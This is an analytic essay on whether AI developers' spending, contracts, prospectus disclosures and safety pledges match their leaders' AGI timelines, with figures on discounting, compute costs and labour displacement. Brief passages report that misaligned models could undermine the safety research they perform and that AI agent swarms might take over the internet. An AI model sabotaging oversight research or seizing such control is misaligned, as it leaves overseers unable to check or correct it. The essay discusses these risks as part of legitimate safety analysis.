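Shorter loans are a better test of whether a borrower expects the boom soon. On the same assumptions, deferring chip rent for five years at the 9% interest that Broadcom charges Anthropic is worthwhile only if the boom starts within about three and a half years. A borrower who expected the boom in ten years would do better to pay the rent immediately, if they had the cash.

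### Property rights, survival and catastrophe

All this assumes that the owners of capital get to keep it. Chow and colleagues think a government might well nationalise a company that built transformative AI. Trammell and Patel expect capital to earn nearly all income, and want governments to tax it heavily for that reason. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sets out the main proposals for sharing the gains.

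Such taxes are a particular risk for a developer with long contracts, because they could take most of its income while it still owed its bills. That would leave it worse off than a collapse of all property rights, which would probably wipe out its debts too. Suppose a site earns $3 billion a year before paying $1 billion for power. A two-thirds tax on the $3 billion would leave just enough to pay for the power and nothing for the owner.

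The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would probably end up owning most capital. He expected new kinds of assets to appear quickly, and AI systems to know much more about them than human investors. *Keeping capital is the challenge* similarly argues that existing capital will hold its value only if owners can still get reliable information.

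A company may also fail while capital as a whole does well. L Rudolf L expects those who are rich when AGI arrives to keep their lead, because they can buy all the superhuman labour they need. One commenter replied that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and having more money, data and chips than its rivals. Incumbents could fall behind more often if AGI made start-ups cheaper to run. Trammell and Patel expect the fastest growth to come from young companies built around AI from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI are young now, but by 2040 they would be incumbents with contracts signed in 2026.

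Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Dos Capital* that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume a world that goes on supporting humanity. A chance that it won't gives people less reason to save, so it adds to δ. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the interest rate is about 8%, and $100 due in fifteen years is worth $32 today, compared with $64 without the risk. A leader who fears disaster should therefore worry less about bills due in the 2040s, as should an optimist. But the same risk also lowers the value of whatever the company would earn by then, so it isn't a reason to sign the contract.

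Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI warned investors in its for-profit company's operating agreement that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It advised them to think of their investment in the spirit of a donation.

Anyone who took that warning literally would count only the returns that arrived before AGI. On Altman's or Hassabis's timeline, a data centre that opened in 2028 would almost never be worth its price as an investment, though a company might still build it for research. Distant bills would also be less worrying, since debt means little if money means little. But in December 2026, OpenAI was asking investors for $20 billion at a valuation of about 25 times its annual revenue. That price makes sense only if investors expect large profits in the 2030s and expect those profits to still buy something.

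## Actions that the replies leave unexplained

OpenAI can sincerely stand by both its old warning about money and its current valuation, because a company can doubt that money will matter after AGI and still sell shares in case it does. Other combinations are harder to defend, because the five replies all depend on assumptions about the same future, such as when AGI arrives, how long revenue takes to follow and how scarce power is afterwards. A company that relies on several replies needs one set of assumptions under which they are all true. Whether any single reply makes an action the best choice for someone with the stated belief is a separate question.

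Two good replies about Anthropic's payments due after 2030 can undercut each other. A defender might say that Anthropic buys cautiously because AGI will be slow to earn money, and that fast growth after AGI will make the bills of the 2030s and 2040s easy to pay. If growth of 15% a year began at once, those bills would have a present value of about $92 billion, compared with $318 billion under ordinary growth. But if AGI arrived in 2028 and took seven years to spread, fast growth would begin only in 2035, and the present value would be about $218 billion. A defender who relies on the seven-year lag therefore can't also use the $92 billion figure.

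### Slow adoption and rapid job losses

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Nine months later, he told Patel that Anthropic had to be careful because large companies adopt AI slowly.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because AI could put many people out of work without bringing in much money. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to between 10% and 20% would put 10 to 27 million more people out of work. If each had earned $60,000 a year, their wages would total $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion. AI that did the same work for a tenth of the price would bring in $60 billion to $160 billion a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI together already earn about $118 billion.

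At such prices, though, Anthropic would have trouble paying for its compute. To break even on its existing contracts, it needs about $160 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, as much as the whole industry would earn from replacing 27 million workers.

A better defence of Amodei is that he is describing two different bad cases. Anthropic checks whether it could survive slow adoption, and Amodei warns the public to prepare for fast adoption. Someone could easily believe both that a five-year lag has a 10% chance and that mass unemployment by 2030 has a 30% chance. This fits his wording, since he said that AI "could" eliminate the jobs and that the lag could possibly be five years. A leader would fail the test by telling lenders to expect slow adoption while telling the public to expect fast adoption.

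### Spending that is both forced and prudent

Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI, while Amodei presents its purchases as responsible. Both claims can be true if Anthropic can spend enough to keep up without owing more than is safe.

If Anthropic's growth kept slowing, it could afford about $55 billion in extra payments before 2031. Matching OpenAI's spending over that period would cost it roughly $276 billion more, because OpenAI's July plan averages $171 billion a year and Anthropic's contracts average about $106 billion. Anthropic's two claims are therefore consistent only if it can keep competing while spending much less than OpenAI. It had managed this by late 2026, when its revenue was higher than OpenAI's even though OpenAI believed it had more compute than Anthropic.

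OpenAI can't call its July plan prudent, since flat revenue would sink it, but Altman has mostly not claimed to be cautious.

### One date in interviews, many in the budget

Amodei does fairly well on this point because he gives odds, and they leave room for a late date.

His co-founder Jack Clark has been less consistent in his emphasis. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark gave a more than 60% chance that AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. A month later, he and Marina Favaro dated that step "20XX?" in their essay. The statements don't contradict each other, since the first leaves a substantial chance of a later date. But someone who read only the essay would prepare for a much wider range of dates than someone who read only the interview.

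OpenAI's spending can hardly contradict Altman's timeline when he hasn't settled on one.

### Long contracts, consumer products and modest orders

The best defence of payments due after 2030 is that long contracts are cheaper per year and power may become more valuable after AGI. This defence seems to require power to stay scarce into the 2040s, which is hard to believe for anyone who expects a century of progress in a few years.

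In fact, the defence requires less than that. The twenty-year contract costs $1 billion a year, starting in 2028. Suppose AGI doubles the market price of power after the first year, and better construction then makes power almost free from 2036. Discounted at 8%, the contract would cost $9.8 billion, while the same power at market prices would cost $10.6 billion. The contract is cheaper even though its last twelve payments buy nearly worthless power. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore sign for twenty years while expecting power to be scarce for only eight. This defence does not cover the uncapped fuel costs.

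Advertising earns OpenAI money quickly, so a short timeline gives little reason to avoid it. The device would pay back too slowly to be justified the same way, so the best argument for it is that OpenAI will still want its own link to users after AGI. Altman may believe that people's habits will last that long, but he would need to argue for it, since it doesn't obviously follow from AGI.

As for buying less compute than a short timeline suggests, the risk of bankruptcy explains Anthropic's restraint well.

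### OpenAI's totals and its timeline

In October 2025, OpenAI publicly set a target of having an AI system that could work as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced the intern on schedule. During those eleven months, its planned spending went from $1.4 trillion over eight years to about $600 billion by 2030, and then to $856 billion.

Much of this variation comes from differences in the periods covered and the definitions used, but the annual rate also fell by 31% in about three months, then rose by 43%, or $51 billion, over the next five. OpenAI kept the same two targets throughout, so the totals changed without a change in its stated timeline.

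The best explanation is that OpenAI prepared the two figures for different audiences. It gave the February figure to investors, who would worry about excessive spending, and prepared the July figure for a computing deal, where a large figure would make it look like a valuable customer. The difference is not evidence that Altman doubts AGI. But if a change of audience can change the total by $50 billion a year, Altman can't cite the total as evidence of his conviction either.

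### Safety work that may finish too late

A company that fears bankruptcy has to plan for AGI coming late, but the dangerous case for safety is AGI coming early. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to pay its bills in all but the worst tenth of outcomes. Equal caution about safety would mean being ready for AGI in all but the fastest tenth of outcomes.

His forecast gives a rough date for this. If the 50% probability is spread evenly between February 2027 and February 2029, the chance of arrival reaches 10% in July 2027. Safety measures ready only in February 2029 would be too late in half of cases.

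Anthropic does not seem confident that it will be ready. On 2 November 2026 it added a warning to its prospectus that its models might improve faster than it could develop, test and install safety, alignment and security measures. IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives long passages of the new text. In them, Anthropic admits that it previously noticed a large speed-up in its own research only after it had happened, and that this could happen again.

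In the same passages, the company is still considering a change to its safety policy that would keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models. Hunt (2026) notes in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* that Anthropic gave no date for the change. Competition can explain why a developer gives safety fewer chips than its fears would suggest, but writing a rule takes no chips. A good rule may be harder to write than outsiders think, but a company that expects to need one "imminently" has a strong reason to finish it.

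In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. The deadline was July 2027, seven months after the date by which Altman later expected OpenAI to declare AGI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had at times struggled to get enough compute. These events came long before Altman's estimate, so they are little evidence of what he believed in 2026. They do suggest that a promised share of compute is less secure than a signed contract with a supplier.

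The best defence of slow preparation is that AI will speed up safety research too. In their June essay, Favaro and Clark describe an experiment in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. A thousand such projects would cost $18 million, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter.

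If safety research is this cheap, funding does not limit it. But the experiment had a clear score, which many safety problems lack, and humans chose both the problem and the scoring. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A company that counts on AI to finish its safety work in time is also relying on the systems it is trying to check. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned investors that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they perform.

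### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. That structure also included a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI has since removed.

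OpenAI's current position is unclear. In April 2026 it published new principles that leave out the promise, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls this a complete reversal on competition. Gioino's (2026) *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* reports that OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise by then.

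Altman's forecasts for OpenAI do not trigger its promise to help another project, because that promise depends on the other project's progress. OpenAI has no obligation to help if it expects to reach AGI first.

Anthropic is an obvious candidate for the other project. With the probability spread evenly as before, Amodei's forecast implies about a 46% chance that a "country of geniuses" will exist by December 2028, just short of the charter's threshold. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less intellectual ability, which raises the odds, but may include physical work, which lowers them. Amodei was also forecasting that somebody would build such a system, not that Anthropic would.

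The clause works worst when developers are evenly matched, which is the situation it was meant for. If four developers were equally close to AGI and certain to reach it within two years, each might have only a 25% chance of getting there first. OpenAI could then reasonably say that no single rival was likely to be first, and all four would keep racing. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival counts as value-aligned.

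A second difficulty is that OpenAI plans to pay for its compute contracts with revenue from competing. If it stopped competing, it would need someone else to take over the compute. The project it was assisting would probably want the chips, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still honor the contracts, but only if that project could afford them.

On the available evidence, OpenAI has not broken the promise. But a company that took both the promise and its own leader's timeline seriously would by now have explained how it would judge whether a rival qualified. Doing so would cost almost nothing, and neither lenders nor competitors are preventing it.

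However, the April change does not suggest that OpenAI doubts AGI is near. A promise to stand aside when AGI is close places no real limit on a company while AGI is decades away. The prospect of having to keep it grows as AGI approaches, so a company that believes AGI is near has more reason to drop the promise than a sceptical one does. But a company preparing to sell shares would also want to drop it, whatever it believed about AGI, so the change is only very weak evidence of a short timeline.

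### What Anthropic told its investors

The State of AI argues that talking about extinction used to have little downside for Anthropic. Such talk set the company apart from its rivals and attracted staff who cared about safety. A prospectus is different because US law lets buyers sue if the company misstates or leaves out an important fact.

However, companies mostly get into legal trouble for saying too little about risk and seldom for warning too much, so their lawyers have good reason to add warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The length alone therefore shows little about what Anthropic's leaders believe.

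The warning that AI might "imminently" bring dramatically faster progress is more informative because it is specific. Anthropic defines the threshold in its safety policy and based the warning on internal estimates for its next models. It said that none of its current models had crossed the threshold. Investors will be able to check the claim fairly soon. The registration took effect on 18 November, the day Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83.

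The threshold is lower than AGI, and lower still than AI that builds its successors unaided. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude do that safely without meaningful human supervision, even if it becomes technically possible. Still, Anthropic was more definite about the speed of progress in a document it could be sued over than in its June essay. That counts against the theory that its leaders talk about short timelines only when they risk nothing by doing so. IT之家 mentions the obvious objection that a prospectus also advertises the company, and a claim to be close to self-improving AI might attract buyers.

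The pattern is reversed for warnings about danger. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that people inside the company share the concern. But Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company.

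There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's brief treatment of extinction in its risk factors. Risk factors help investors compare investments, and someone who sold Anthropic shares for fear of extinction would have nowhere safer to put the money. A disaster that humanity survives is different because it could ruin Anthropic and spare other companies. Anthropic discusses that case at more length and warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage.

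Amodei's interviews and the prospectus differ mainly in emphasis. Anyone who read only the prospectus would learn that Anthropic considers extinction possible, but would be unlikely to guess that its chief executive puts the chance at 10 percent or more.

### The proposal for a coordinated slowdown

In their June essay, Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave society time to prepare. They said that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This would require several companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. One company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company led.

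Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic made this proposal just as it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic's contracts also seem hard to reconcile with a pause, because it needs revenue to pay for them.

A coordinated pause would probably not bankrupt Anthropic, because customers would have no better model to leave for. If revenue merely levelled off, as on the slow path described earlier, Anthropic could still pay its bills until the end of 2030. A pause by Anthropic alone would be far more dangerous, because rivals would soon overtake it. Anthropic's offer to pause only if others do too is therefore consistent with both its contracts and its fear of rivals.

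Anthropic may also never have to honour the offer. The essay compares the task to the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. It says that such inspection systems took decades to build and that "we don't have that long." Someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving by early 2029 should expect the conditions for a pause to come too late, unless governments move much faster than they did with missiles. A promise that depends on an unlikely condition is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

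Critics disagree about Anthropic's motive. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic understated both the dangers and the difficulty of controlling them. Whether Anthropic spends money and political effort on verification is a better test of its motive than either reading. It promised research and meetings with governments and rivals, which are cheap compared with its compute and are among the first things a sincere believer would do.

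### Divided companies and useful forecasts

Some of the mismatch between words and actions may arise because different people are responsible for each. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was among the first names on the list. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

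OpenAI was then planning to spend $856 billion on compute. Its finance staff were presumably thinking about customers, Pachocki about keeping control of automated research, and its lenders about being repaid. They could all have been sincere.

If lenders and boards explain the gap between actions and stated beliefs, then actions that a chief executive can take without them should fit those beliefs better. They don't consistently do so. No lender prevented OpenAI from publishing a test for its charter promise, and it seems unlikely that a lender insisted on a hardware start-up.

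Anthropic can't easily blame its shareholders either. According to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest elects most of the board. Anthropic must also legally balance profit against its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. It still needs the agreement of suppliers and lenders, which explains the length of its power contracts but does little to explain the state of its safety policy.

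Forecasting AGI can help leaders recruit and raise money, and this is the other common explanation for why they do it. The State of AI mentions Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. But a leader who sincerely expected AGI soon would tell recruits and investors the same thing, so a forecast's usefulness is little evidence that it is insincere.

If fundraising drove the forecasts, leaders would make their boldest ones when they most needed money. But in December 2026, when OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion round, Altman's forecasts were vaguer than they had been in August. He may have been avoiding a prediction that would soon be tested. Anthropic also warned investors about slower revenue growth, which would not have helped it sell shares. Fundraising probably affects how leaders phrase their forecasts, and perhaps which ones they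 repeat, but it doesn't explain these cases.

### Verdicts on particular actions

The table judges each action by the best reply available to someone who holds the stated belief.

| Action | Best reply | What the reply costs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's payments due after 2030 | Long contracts are cheaper per year, and power may gain value after AGI | Anthropic must expect power to stay scarce for some years after AGI | Explained, except for uncapped fuel costs |
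| Advertising in ChatGPT | Revenue helps to pay for compute | OpenAI must expect to need more data centres after the ones it is building | Explained, though the sums are small |
| OpenAI's consumer device | A direct link to users may keep its value after AGI | People's habits must survive AGI | Unexplained without that assumption |
| Anthropic's modest compute orders | The date of large revenue is uncertain, and a mistake could mean bankruptcy | Its leaders must admit that late revenue is quite likely | Explained |
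| OpenAI's changing spending totals | Periods, definitions and audiences changed | OpenAI can't cite the totals as proof of conviction | Explained, but not by any belief about AGI |
| Safety measures that may be late | AI will speed up safety research | Developers must trust AI to do work that they can't fully check | Partly explained; unfinished rules are the hardest to excuse |
| No published test for OpenAI's charter promise | No rival may have met the trigger | OpenAI must judge that no safety-minded rival is close to beating it | No proven breach, but the silence is unexplained |
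| Anthropic's brief treatment of extinction in its prospectus | Investors couldn't avoid the loss by buying something else | Anthropic's public warnings are stronger than its formal ones | Mostly explained |
| Anthropic's call for a slowdown while it keeps racing | Pausing alone would mainly help rivals | The promise depends on inspections that may not exist in time | Consistent, but cheap to make |
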